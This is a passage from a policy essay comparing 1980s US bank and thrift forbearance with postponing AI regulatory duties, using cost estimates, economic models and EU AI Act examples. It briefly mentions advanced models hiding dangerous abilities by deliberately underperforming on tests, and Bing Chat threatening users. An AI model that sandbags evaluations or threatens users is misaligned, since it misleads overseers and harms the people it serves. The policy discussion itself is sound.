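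But interest rates fell for S&Ls too, so rates cannot explain why the two groups fared so differently. Nor can the certificates, since the Bank Board offered its own version to S&Ls. GAO's *Net Worth Certificate Assistance Programs* (1984) found that the Bank Board's programme covered fewer institutions and gave each less help, yet would admit more of the weak ones because it gave credit for unrealised gains on land and buildings. The national commission on the crisis attributed the FDIC's better results partly to its limits on growth and its more sparing use of accounting devices. The FDIC also had more money and stronger supervision than its counterpart, so the comparison cannot show how much any single condition mattered.

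### Farm banks and the limits of blaming bad luck

Farmers borrowed heavily in the 1970s, when crop prices and land values were rising. Adjusted for inflation, US farm income fell from $92.1 billion in 1973 to $8.2 billion in 1983, and the average price of farmland dropped by 34 percent between 1982 and 1987. Many farmers could not repay their loans. In 1985, 62 agricultural banks failed, more than half of all US bank failures that year, according to the FDIC's *Banking and the Agricultural Problems of the 1980s*.

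In March 1986 federal supervisors agreed not to act against certain farm and energy lenders whose capital had fallen below the minimum. According to the FDIC's *Banking Legislation and Regulation*, a bank still needed capital of at least 4 percent of assets, and its weakness had to come from the economy rather than mismanagement. It also had to submit a plan to restore its capital within seven years and report its progress annually.

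Few banks joined at first. By early June the OCC had received 14 applications and admitted four banks. Farm-state politicians and bankers complained that the programme was too strict, so in 1987 supervisors dropped the 4 percent minimum and opened the programme to any bank that could blame economic problems outside its control. Supervisors admitted 52 banks in 1986, 156 in 1987 and 93 in the next two years, 301 in all. One year after leaving the programme, 201 were operating independently, 35 had merged without FDIC help, and 65 (22 percent) had failed.

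In 1987 Congress added a second programme, which let small farm banks spread their losses on farm loans over seven years. All three federal banking agencies had objected, comparing it to cooking the books. Of the 33 banks that took part only in this programme, 27 were still independent a year after leaving, two had merged and four had failed.

Here too the economy improved soon after the first programme opened. Problem loans at agricultural banks peaked at 6.7 percent of all their loans in mid-1986 and fell to 2.6 percent by the end of 1990. The FDIC's figures also lack a comparison group of equally weak banks that did not receive forbearance, so it is unclear how many of the 236 survivors would have survived without it. The risk to the insurer was small because the average bank in the main programme had only $43 million in assets.

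The farm banks also show how hard it is to tell bad luck from bad management. From 1984 to 1986, 105 farm banks failed in 96 farming counties, and most were in counties where other farm banks stayed profitable. If the local economy had been the main cause, the failures would have clustered in fewer counties. Among agricultural banks operating in 1982, 10.3 percent of the fifth that had lent out the largest share of their assets failed in 1986 or 1987, more than six times the rate for the others. The FDIC study concludes that many of the failed banks might have survived if the farm economy had held up, but also that more cautious managers could have prevented many failures.

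### Loans that never recovered

The largest US banks had a different problem in 1982, when Mexico stopped repaying principal to foreign banks. Their loans to Latin America averaged 160 percent of their capital, according to a Cato Institute article, so losing five-eighths of that money would have made the average bank insolvent. Federal Reserve History's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s* explains that supervisors let the banks delay recording the losses because they feared that full recognition would make the banks insolvent.

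Banks kept renewing the loans and used the time to build up capital. As the practice was ending, the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Wise to Bite Bullet on Loans* quoted a bankers' joke that "a rolling loan gathers no loss". In 1987 Citibank set aside $3.3 billion against its loans to developing countries, more than 30 percent of the total, and other banks soon did the same. By then it was clear that borrowers would not repay most of the loans. The 1990 Cato Institute article describes banks as much better placed to accept the losses than they had been eight years earlier.

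Supervisors had no formal programme for these banks, so there is no count of how many were admitted and how many recovered. But waiting helped because the banks used the time to build enough capital to survive the loss. Waiting alone would not have worked, because it did not make the loans good.

| Case | Original cause | Terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings and loans | Interest rates | Looser rules for the whole industry, with freedom to grow until 1984 | Of 237 insolvent in 1982, 68 were solvent by 1987 |
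| Mutual savings banks | Interest rates | Screening, a business plan, limits on growth | Of 29 admitted, 22 needed no more help |
| Farm and energy banks | Fall in farm and energy incomes | Screening, a plan to restore capital within seven years | Of 301 admitted, 236 survived and 65 failed |
| Lenders to developing countries | Borrowers unable to repay | Informal delay in recording losses | Banks built up capital, but most of the loans stayed bad |

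The survival rates are not directly comparable, because the groups started in different conditions and researchers followed them for different periods.

### From the FDIC's conditions to a test for AI

*Other Resolution Alternatives*, the FDIC's guidance, recommends four conditions for using forbearance, though it notes that some people think regulators should never use it. The bank should be well managed and have a reasonable chance of survival. Supervisors should watch it closely after granting relief, and end the relief if the bank deteriorates past a point they chose in advance. The FDIC was partly judging its own programmes, but the contrast with S&Ls supports these lessons.

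The first two conditions concern the diagnosis, and the other two limit the damage if the diagnosis is wrong. All four can serve as questions about delaying an AI duty.

| FDIC condition | Question about an AI delay |
|---|---|
| Sound management | Have the people asking for time done everything they could without the missing item? |
| Reasonable chance of survival | What exactly is missing, who is producing it, and will its arrival be enough for the duty to work? |
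| Close monitoring | Can an outsider check whether the work is advancing and whether the risk is growing? |
| Preset exit | What result, by what date, would show that the forecast was wrong? |

The second question covers whether the missing item will be enough, because most of the insolvent S&Ls did not recover even after interest rates fell. The third is about growing risk, because S&Ls used their extra time to expand. An AI developer that puts an untested system into many more workplaces during a delay could likewise leave regulators with a larger problem than the one they postponed.

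The result of the test depends on the shortage. Suppose a European standard for measuring the accuracy of hiring software is late, but its drafters have settled the technical content and only a final vote and publication remain. The companies resemble a savings bank with sound mortgages, because the cause of their difficulty is external and there is good reason to expect it to end. A short delay is justified for the duties that depend on the standard, plus some time for companies to apply it. Officials should still check the drafters' record. If the drafters have already postponed completion three times by six months each, their latest promise to finish in six months deserves little trust.

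A harder case is a government that names an authority to supervise high-risk AI but gives it no money for inspectors. Waiting does not produce a budget. FSLIC was short of money for years, partly because the industry it supervised opposed giving it more. Officials should treat such a shortage as temporary only once the legislature has approved the money and the authority has a start date. Even then, the shortage may justify delaying inspections but not companies' safety duties, since a company can test its own system and keep records before there are inspectors. The exception is a product that needs outside approval before sale, because the company cannot comply until someone can give that approval.

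Some duties depend on a safety test that nobody yet knows how to build, such as one that reliably detects whether an advanced AI model is hiding dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming. Researchers may need one year or ten to develop such a test, so any new start date would be a guess. The closest banking case is the developing-country loans, where waiting was useful because banks built up protection against a loss that time would not remove. A regulator could postpone the test but require other precautions until it exists, such as limits on who can use the model and human approval of its riskier actions. Postponing the test without requiring anything in its place would repeat the Bank Board's mistake.

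Finally, a company may not have tried to prepare. Suppose that a developer has a year's notice of a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Shortly before the deadline it asks for another year, but it has not chosen anyone to receive reports from its engineers or written down what counts as an incident. Everything it needs from outside the company is already available, so it fails the first question and should not get the extension. Companies will rarely admit to this, and a regulator may struggle to tell a neglected duty from a difficult one. The farm bank example suggests comparing the applicant with other developers. If those of similar size with similar products are ready, the applicant's difficulty probably comes from its own choices, and another year may well end with the same request.

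## Estimating what waiting has cost in banking

Counting the thrifts that recovered shows how often waiting worked, but not whether those recoveries saved enough money to cover the extra losses on the thrifts that failed later. To find out, researchers have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if supervisors had acted sooner. Economists have done this in several ways, and most of their results imply that waiting was expensive, but the amounts depend heavily on what they assume about the cost of acting early.

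### Closing weak thrifts in 1980

In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson (1992) started with every thrift that regulators could have acted against, including those that later recovered. At the end of 1979, 996 of the 4,038 FSLIC-insured thrifts fell short of the minimum capital standard. Nine closed and 35 merged during 1980, which left 952 that regulators had allowed to keep operating.

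To find the cost of prompt closure, DeGennaro and Thomson revalued the thrifts' loans, securities and fixed-rate deposits at December 1979 interest rates. By this measure, only 55 of the 952 thrifts were solvent. After adding legal and selling costs, they estimated that closing the insolvent ones in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion.

By July 1992, 361 of the 952 thrifts had closed as independent institutions, at a cost of $49.7 billion. That figure overstates how much more delay cost than prompt closure would have, because an insurer that pays in 1990 instead of 1980 can earn interest on the money for ten years. Converting each payment to its value in mid-1980, using the interest rate on government debt, reduces the total to $20.34 billion. That is still more than twice the cost of prompt closure, and it leaves out some of the damage. For example, another 103 thrifts merged into outside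 institutions that later failed, at a cost of $12.06 billion in 1980 value.

Including the survivors avoids a bias in an earlier estimate. In 1991, Bartholomew, at the Congressional Budget Office, calculated that prompt closure could have saved as much as $66 billion, but counted only thrifts whose closure cost the insurer money. A strict regulator would also have paid to close some thrifts that later recovered, and omitting that expense overstates the cost of delay.

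The main weakness of DeGennaro and Thomson's estimate is that it makes early action look easy. They allowed only 0.5 percent of assets for legal and administrative costs, although FSLIC would have had to deal with almost a quarter of the industry at once. They also had to guess how long the thrifts' loans and deposits would run, because thrifts did not report this until 1984. Their least favourable guesses raised the cost of prompt closure to $14.71 billion, still $5.63 billion less than the cost of waiting. (The paper gives this gap as $6.73 billion, which does not match its other figures.) The estimate also benefits from hindsight, because interest rates kept rising until May 1981 and closing thrifts in 1980 would have avoided losses that no regulator could have been sure were coming.

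### Charging for the insurer's support

Suppose a thrift owes $10 million more than its assets are worth and stays open only because its insurer, FSLIC, guarantees its deposits. Kane and Yu treated this guarantee as an investment. A private investor who put $10 million into such a risky business would demand shares and a high return, but FSLIC received neither. Kane and Yu counted the return it gave up as an opportunity cost of 20 percent a year, or $2 million in this example.

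They applied the idea to the reports that thrifts filed from 1985 to 1989, revaluing each thrift's assets and debts at market rates. By this measure, more thrifts were insolvent than the industry's own accounts showed. They then estimated what it would have cost to close all the insolvent thrifts at the end of each year, under three assumptions about the expense of liquidating them.

| Year | Insolvent thrifts | Combined shortfall ($ billion) | Closure cost if disposal takes 0.5% of assets | If it takes 9% | If it takes 15% |
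|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1,073 | 31.8 | 34.7 | 83.7 | 118.2 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 45.5 | 49.0 | 108.3 | 150.2 |
| 1987 | 868 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 88.6 | 117.1 |
| 1988 | 705 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 96.2 | 126.4 |
| 1989 | 676 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 87.4 | 116.9 |

Lawrence White, an economist who had helped to run the Bank Board, argued in 1991 that by 1986 it was too late for FSLIC to cut its losses by much. Kane and Yu's results partly support him. With disposal costs at 9 percent, waiting from the end of 1986 to the end of 1987 would have saved $15.7 billion, even after counting the cost of the insurer's support. Thrifts that became insolvent during that year added only $4.2 billion in new shortfalls.

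Waiting one more year would have lost $12.1 billion, and new shortfalls came to $23.5 billion. The cost of closure rose between 1987 and 1988 under all three assumptions, so Kane and Yu disagreed with White and concluded that FSLIC could still have limited its losses by acting in 1987. A one-year delay would have saved money in two of the four years, not counting newly insolvent thrifts, but regulators could not have known in advance which years those would be. Even in good years, most of the gains at a recovering thrift went to its owners rather than to the insurer.

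The calculation is weakest on the cost of disposal. Estimates for 1986 range from $49 billion to $150 billion, a much wider gap than the change from one year to the next. Kane and Yu considered the lowest figures implausible, given what closures cost from 1988 to 1992. The 20 percent return is also a judgement, and it measures income FSLIC never received, not money it paid out.

### Moving the closure dates of 433 banks

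White returned to the cost of delay after the 2008 financial crisis. By then, US law required supervisors to take set steps as a bank's capital fell, and to deal with the bank within 90 days once its capital dropped to about 2 percent of assets. But a bank can postpone this by being slow to admit that its loans have gone bad. In *When time is not on our side*, Cole and White (2017) asked how much the FDIC would have saved if supervisors had used a more accurate measure of capital.

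Their measure takes a standard percentage off the value of a bank's bad loans and other problem assets, whatever the bank expects to recover. For example, a hypothetical bank has assets of $100 million and reported capital of $5 million. Borrowers have stopped paying on $8 million of its loans, and it has set nothing aside for the losses. A 50 percent write-down of those loans would reduce its capital to $1 million, about 1 percent of assets, and the bank would be due for closure even though its published accounts still show 5 percent.

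Cole and White applied this test to 433 commercial banks that closed between 2007 and 2014. The banks had fallen below 2 percent an average of 12 to 18 months before they closed, according to *Close failing banks before they cost US billions of dollars, says study* (2017), a summary from Cole's university. Closing them at that point could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC estimated it lost on them.

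Supervisors could have calculated the measure at the time, so the estimate relies less on hindsight than a comparison with 1980 does. Chernykh and Cole (2015), in *How should we measure bank capital adequacy for triggering Prompt Corrective Action?*, found that the measure predicted failures during the crisis better than the official ratios, even among banks that supervisors classed as well capitalised. But Cole and White's total covers only banks that eventually closed. Like Bartholomew's, it leaves out the cost of closing banks that would have failed the test and then recovered, which is one reason to treat $18.5 billion as an upper bound.

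### Strict and lenient examiners

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) offers a more recent check on that figure. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many US banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, some banks were due for a federal examination next and others for a state one, for reasons unrelated to their health. The paper compares these two groups, using about 3,600 otherwise similar banks in total.

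Banks assigned a federal examiner early in the crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, which roughly doubled the usual failure rate. Those that failed closed 432 days sooner, and the insurer's losses on them were lower by 9.2 percent of assets, compared with an average loss of 22 percent. Because only 116 banks in the sample failed, the margin of error on the saving runs from about zero to 19 percent of assets.

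Speed accounts for only part of this saving. Strict examiners also made banks pay out less to shareholders, which left more money to absorb losses, and probably closed some banks that were in better condition. Correia and colleagues calculate that faster closure explains at most a third of the saving, or 3.2 percent of assets. That is about 15 percent of the average loss, well under Cole and White's 37 percent for a similar change in timing. The two figures come from different samples, but the comparison suggests that lax supervision during a delay causes more of the damage than the delay itself.

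Strict supervision also had drawbacks. The strictly supervised banks lent less during the crisis, including in types of lending with low default rates, and cut staff and branches. Selling a failed bank early in a crisis can also be difficult. From 2009 to 2011, the FDIC's auctions attracted between a third and a half as many bidders as from 2012 to 2014.

### The boom and bust in lenient states

Forbearance affects the wider economy as well as causing losses to an insurer. Hundtofte compared growth across US states, using the share of each state's banking industry that regulators had left open with capital below 3 percent of assets. Regulators may have been most lenient where the economy was already weak, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Hundtofte therefore looked for instruments, meaning facts that changed how much forbearance a state received but had no other obvious effect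 on its economy in the 1980s.

One instrument was whether a state had historically chartered savings banks. The idea of savings banks reached Philadelphia from Scotland in 1816, and only 19 states had adopted it by the early 1900s. In those states, the FDIC supervised more of the thrift industry. The FDIC could close weak institutions sooner than FSLIC because it had more than 3,500 employees in 1980, while FSLIC had 34.

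The other instrument used regional differences within FSLIC's territory. Twelve regional offices supervised savings and loans, and some were habitually slower than others to close them. The offices' district boundaries had been drawn in the Great Depression. Hundtofte predicted forbearance in each state from the average in the other states of its district.

While forbearance lasted, states with more of it had a property boom. Hundtofte compared a state at the 25th percentile of forbearance with one at the 75th. House prices rose about 2.2 percentage points a year faster in the more lenient state, which also had higher rates of job creation and job destruction but no clear gain in total output. After forbearance ended in 1989, house prices and job creation fell back sharply in the lenient states, and their output fell by more than 3 percent on average.

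Banks in lenient states, including those that had not needed forbearance, also moved into riskier lending, such as loans to property developers, and kept lending as vacancy rates rose. Among banks with similar capital, those in more lenient states held more high-risk loans, perhaps because they had to compete with reckless neighbours. Hundtofte did not use the instruments for this result, so it is only a correlation. Among banks below the 3 percent line, those with the least capital did not hold the most high-risk loans, which complicates the usual account of gambling.

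It is hard to tell how much of the harm in these results came from waiting and how much came from ending the wait. Congress reimposed normal requirements on the whole industry in 1989, and a national recession began the following year. Lenient states had more weak banks to deal with then. A slower return to normal rules might have made the fall smaller, or it might have prolonged the risky lending.

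### Evidence in favour of waiting

Some research finds that forbearance does no harm to growth, or even helps it. Hundtofte cites a 2008 cross-country comparison of banking crises by Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, which found a weak positive link between forbearance and growth. They measured growth during the crises. Hundtofte's results would agree with theirs if the data stopped five years after the first interest-rate shock in 1980, but later years reverse the conclusion. An evaluation that ends before the delay does can therefore miss the later harm to growth.

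Bank closures also do lasting damage to local economies. When two Texas banking groups collapsed, in 1988 and 1992, the FDIC closed 56 of their healthy subsidiaries along with the insolvent lead banks. Because these subsidiaries were sound, local economic trouble could not have caused their closure. Ashcraft (2003), in *Are Banks Really Special?*, found that lending fell in the counties they served and real income there dropped permanently by about 3 percent.

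The estimates of the insurer's losses omit this kind of harm, so they overstate the benefit of acting early. The amount of harm depends heavily on how the regulator acts, though. In the published version of the research, Ashcraft (2005) found that outright closures did more damage than mergers arranged with government help. Correia and colleagues report that other banks bought more than 500 of the 557 US commercial banks that failed after 2000. A modern closure therefore seldom leaves customers without a bank. And if an insolvent bank will not recover, leaving it open only postpones the local loss.

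There is also a theoretical case for patience. *Optimal forbearance of bank resolution* models a regulator who watches uninsured depositors withdraw their money after bad news and must choose when to step in. In the model, fast intervention cannot both minimise public losses and be the best policy overall. The studies that measure only the insurer's costs can therefore mislead, because the cheapest policy for the insurer may be too strict for everyone else.

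The cost of the relief that regulators gave banks during the coronavirus pandemic is hard to estimate by any of these methods. Only four US banks failed in 2020 and none in the next two years, so there are almost no closure costs to compare. Governments also supported households and businesses directly, which kept many loans from going bad. The low number of failures is therefore weak evidence that the relief itself was harmless.

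### Records an AI regulator would need

Economists could estimate what these delays cost because thrifts and banks had filed detailed accounts for years and the insurers had recorded the cost of each closure. In 1979, however, thrifts did not report when their loans and deposits would fall due, and that gap alone meant DeGennaro and Thomson could estimate the cost of prompt closure only as a range several billion dollars wide. An AI regulator that postpones a duty without collecting any information will have far less data for estimating what the delay cost.

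The EU has postponed duties for high-risk AI that would have applied to hiring software from August 2026. To estimate the harm from that delay later, someone would need at least the following records.

| Record | What it might contain for hiring software | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the duty would have covered | All such systems in use on the original start date, including any that companies later withdraw or rename | Avoids counting only the systems that went wrong |
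| The shortfall at the start | Which bias and accuracy tests each supplier had run, and the results | Shows how far each system was from compliance |
| Growth during the delay | The number of employers and applicants affected each quarter | Separates a worse product from a more widely used one |
| Harm | Wrongful rejections, with dates and software versions | Takes the place of the insurer's losses |
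| The cost of complying | Spending and cancelled products at suppliers that met the duty early | Shows what the public and companies gained from the delay |

The record of harm is the hardest to keep, because complaints would come mostly from well-informed applicants. A regulator could instead have independent testers re-examine a random sample of decisions every few months, using the same method each time. Without a baseline from before the delay or early in it, the regulator could not tell from later figures whether the software had become better or worse.

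Someone should also decide what a wrongful rejection costs before the results arrive. Kane and Yu's estimates varied threefold depending on one assumption about disposal costs. The value of a lost job opportunity is at least as uncertain, and both supporters and critics of a delay will be tempted to choose the figure that suits them. Publishing a range at the start would make that harder. Record-keeping should also continue for several years after the duty takes effect, since the largest costs in Hundtofte's study appeared only after forbearance had ended.

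If a delay applies to everyone at once, even good records can't be used to measure its effect, because there is no comparison group. The EU's exemption for systems already in use doesn't solve this problem. Suppliers can choose whether to launch just before or just after the new deadline, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to launch early. The examiners' rota allowed a fair comparison because banks did not choose when they were examined. A regulator with too few staff to inspect every company could draw lots to decide which to inspect first, then compare those companies with the ones still waiting.

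## Weighing what a delay teaches against the harm meanwhile

Postponing an AI duty may give officials time to understand the technology better and write a better rule, a benefit that bank supervisors did not get from forbearance. Officials have to weigh that benefit against the harm the duty would have prevented in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict AI rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. They think governments are bad at predicting how a technology will develop. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost immediately. A premature rule can also do lasting damage, because regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. Winter and Bullock cite the argument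 that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, and that many people died as a result.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives a similar account of recent AI policy. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory independent testing, with a government power to block a model's release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the timing and content of such rules, but its account shows how a government could postpone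 detailed requirements and still collect the evidence needed to write them.

Knowledge about AI will grow whether or not a particular duty is in force. Waiting for that knowledge is useful only if starting early would waste money or create a bad rule that is hard to replace. A regulator that can amend a rule within a few months gains little by waiting, because it can apply the rule now and correct it later.

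### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting to learn more about a technology before controlling it leads to what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot predict its social effects. By the time those effects are visible, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily. The law review essay *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this is partly because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those who benefit from it then resist attempts to control it.

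Suppose an employer starts using software to screen job applications in 2026. By 2028 it may have dismissed the staff who used to read them and redesigned its application forms to suit the software. A rule that would have cost it little in 2026 could then force it to rebuild its hiring process, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule. A legal exemption for systems already in use, like the EU's, makes the problem worse.

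Regulators can err by acting too early or too late, so the dilemma does not settle when they should act. The precautionary principle favours acting early. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes it as the principle that governments should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty if the delay could have irreversible consequences. The paper applies this principle to the risk that AI causes human extinction, so its argument carries less weight for duties that deal with smaller or reversible harms.

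Winter and Bullock reply that the strictest version of the principle leaves out the harm that regulation can do. They add that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic. They object less to the EU's version, which weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate. But that comparison depends on how quickly people learn about a harm and whether they can still reverse it by then.

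### Two models of learning about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove harmful. Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very damaging uses, an event they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is:

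yearly change in μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here μ is the estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. In the example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it afterwards, and the damage in each would be between one and five times its output.

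With these figures, society should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new technology if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. Society should adopt a better technology more slowly partly because its damage grows with its capabilities. Its expected future gains are also so large that a short wait loses little of their value. Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting the results, which depend on their assumptions.

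Under their formula, a short delay also teaches little if knowledge comes only from the passage of time. The EU's longer postponement is 16 months. Going that long without a disaster would lower the model's estimated risk from 20 percent to about 19 percent, and going 20 years would lower it only to about 8 percent.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a technology used by everyone brings benefits worth 100 in each of two periods, with a 35 percent chance that it also does damage of 300 in each period. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of the market using it. Benefits and damage in the second period count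 for 90 percent as much as those in the first.

| Share of the market using it in the first period | Expected value if society can withdraw it | Expected value if society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 24.5 | 8.8 |
| All | 53.5 | −9.5 |

The expected damage is 105 per period, 5 more than the benefit, so a regulator that could not learn whether the technology is safe would keep it off the market. If society can withdraw the technology, the best choice is to let everyone use it immediately. That loses 5 on average in the first period but reveals whether the technology is safe, with a 65 percent chance of keeping the full benefit in the second. If society cannot withdraw it, full use risks making the damage permanent, so a limited release is better.

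Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because in their model society can discover harm without anyone using the technology. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, there is no need to expose the public to learn about it. Gans notes that testing before release is already common for drugs and many physical products. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, as with a social media algorithm or students' use of AI for schoolwork.

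The models therefore differ mainly in how people learn, and their conclusions are closer when adoption is hard to reverse. In that case, Gans also finds that the prospect of learning should make a regulator who is optimistic about the technology more cautious. The models also treat damage differently: it grows with the technology's capabilities in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but stays the same in both periods in Gans's. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a policy that could use both kinds of learning. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a controlled trial, then uses the results to decide whether the product may stay on the market.

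All of these models are about when people should start using a technology. Postponing a safety duty is a different decision, because the technology spreads anyway, with fewer checks. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is therefore an argument against postponing duties that would slow adoption where the potential harm is greatest. They cite the EU's high-risk category as a policy that treats sectors differently according to risk.

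Wider use reveals harm sooner in Gans's model, which could be a reason to postpone obligations, but the model assumes that harm has a good chance of being noticed once it occurs. Regulators learn nothing from a million rejections by biased hiring software if nobody examines them. The EU's delay also covers record-keeping, which weakens one of the ways regulators could have learned from wider use. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that could identify harms while there is still time to limit them. Postponing a duty for a whole market is a poor substitute, because it exposes everyone and does not require anyone to record the results.

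### Demands for evidence as a means of delay

Opponents of AI rules often say governments should wait for better evidence of harm. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on advanced AI in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. A group of 17 researchers has also argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

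Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies control much of the relevant information and have reasons to withhold it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that could later be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a chatbot to avoid openly insulting a group, but it may still describe that group in subtly biased ways.

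A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. An AI system with no recorded disasters may be safe, or it may not yet have been exposed to the conditions in which it fails.

Casper and colleagues compare current calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Companies can use such demands to stall, as these cases show, but some people who ask for evidence sincerely want it. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers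 had business ties that their article did not list. That is a good reason to examine the article closely, but it does not make the argument wrong.

Their most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, while process rules govern how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to hurry with process rules, because those produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 evidence-producing measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States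 had fully adopted one.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that process rules usually cost developers little, and that leading companies have already promised to do some of what the rules would require. But it does not estimate the total cost of all 15 rules it proposes, which could be significant for a smaller developer. Some process rules are also not ready to apply. An independent risk assessment, for example, is of little use if the assessor does not know how to detect the risk. Even so, before postponing a duty for lack of evidence, officials should check whether the duty would itself supply some of that evidence.

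### Deferring rules to win a race

Some politicians and companies support delay for a reason unrelated to learning. They argue that safety rules would slow their country's developers and let a rival, usually China or the United States, take the lead in AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) sums up this position as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if three things are true: a lead gained by avoiding regulation will last, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first improves security by more than weaker safeguards reduce it.

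Abiri doubts that a lead will last. In January 2024 the best US model scored 9.3 percent higher than the best Chinese one on a popular ranking of chatbots. By February 2025 the gap was 1.7 percent, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure for AI. Those figures are old for a field that changes so quickly, and a gap that has narrowed can widen again. A lead of a few months might also be valuable if a country could use it to strengthen its defences or speed up its AI research, but supporters of delay would need to explain how the country would use that time.

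The evidence that regulation need not slow developers is mixed. Abiri points out that the median time US regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress introduced user fees in 1992 and later passed other reforms. This shows that a regulator with enough money and clear procedures can work faster, but ten months would still be a long wait for an AI developer. Abiri also notes that China regulates its own developers, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months during a mandatory security assessment. This undermines the idea that Chinese companies face no restrictions, but it also shows that safety rules can delay a product. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules are costly, citing an estimate that US banking reforms after the 2008 crisis cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

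Abiri argues that the capabilities developed in a race soon spread to rivals and criminals, so a country that removes its safeguards to move faster may end up less safe. This probably depends on the safeguard. Protecting a model from theft helps to preserve a country's lead, so postponing a security duty would make that lead harder to keep.

*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes a mathematical model of such a race. Teams can take safety precautions or skip them, and those that skip them develop AI s times as fast. In one set of results, regulation is needed when the risk of disaster from skipping precautions is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, that range is 33 to 78 percent. At lower risks, the gains from speed outweigh the risk and a strict rule would stifle useful innovation, while teams choose to be careful without a rule when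 the risk is higher. These percentages come from an idealised race and are not a guide to how much risk a society should accept.

Han's results also depend on how long the race lasts. In the simulations, teams that ignore safety always win when the race can be won quickly, so regulation is needed. This weakens the argument that safety rules can be postponed because the race is nearly over.

Even a strong version of the race argument would justify only some delays. It might justify delaying a duty that holds back the most advanced models, but rivalry between the United States and China is no reason to postpone bias tests for software that screens job applications.

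### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the arguments for and against a delay interact. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a fully effective rule would prevent 1 unit of harm in the first month, and that this amount grows by a fixed rate g each month as more people use the systems or the systems become more dangerous. Over a delay of m months, the total is:

H = ((1 + g)^m − 1) / g

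With no growth, H equals the number of months, so a 16-month delay allows 16 units of harm. At 5 percent growth a month the total is 23.7 units, and at 10 percent it is 35.9.

This assumes that the rule would have worked perfectly from the start and cost nothing. A fairer estimate needs three more terms. E is the share of the harm that the rule would prevent if it started on time, without the missing technical standards. C is the compliance cost that the delay saves, expressed in the same units as the harm. L is the lasting harm from systems that the delay exempts for good. The delay is worthwhile if:

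C > E × H + L

The table gives the right-hand side, the total harm caused by a 16-month delay, for several values of E and L.

| If the rule started on time | No growth | 5% a month | 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would prevent all of the harm | 16.0 | 23.7 | 35.9 |
| It would prevent half | 8.0 | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| It would prevent a quarter | 4.0 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
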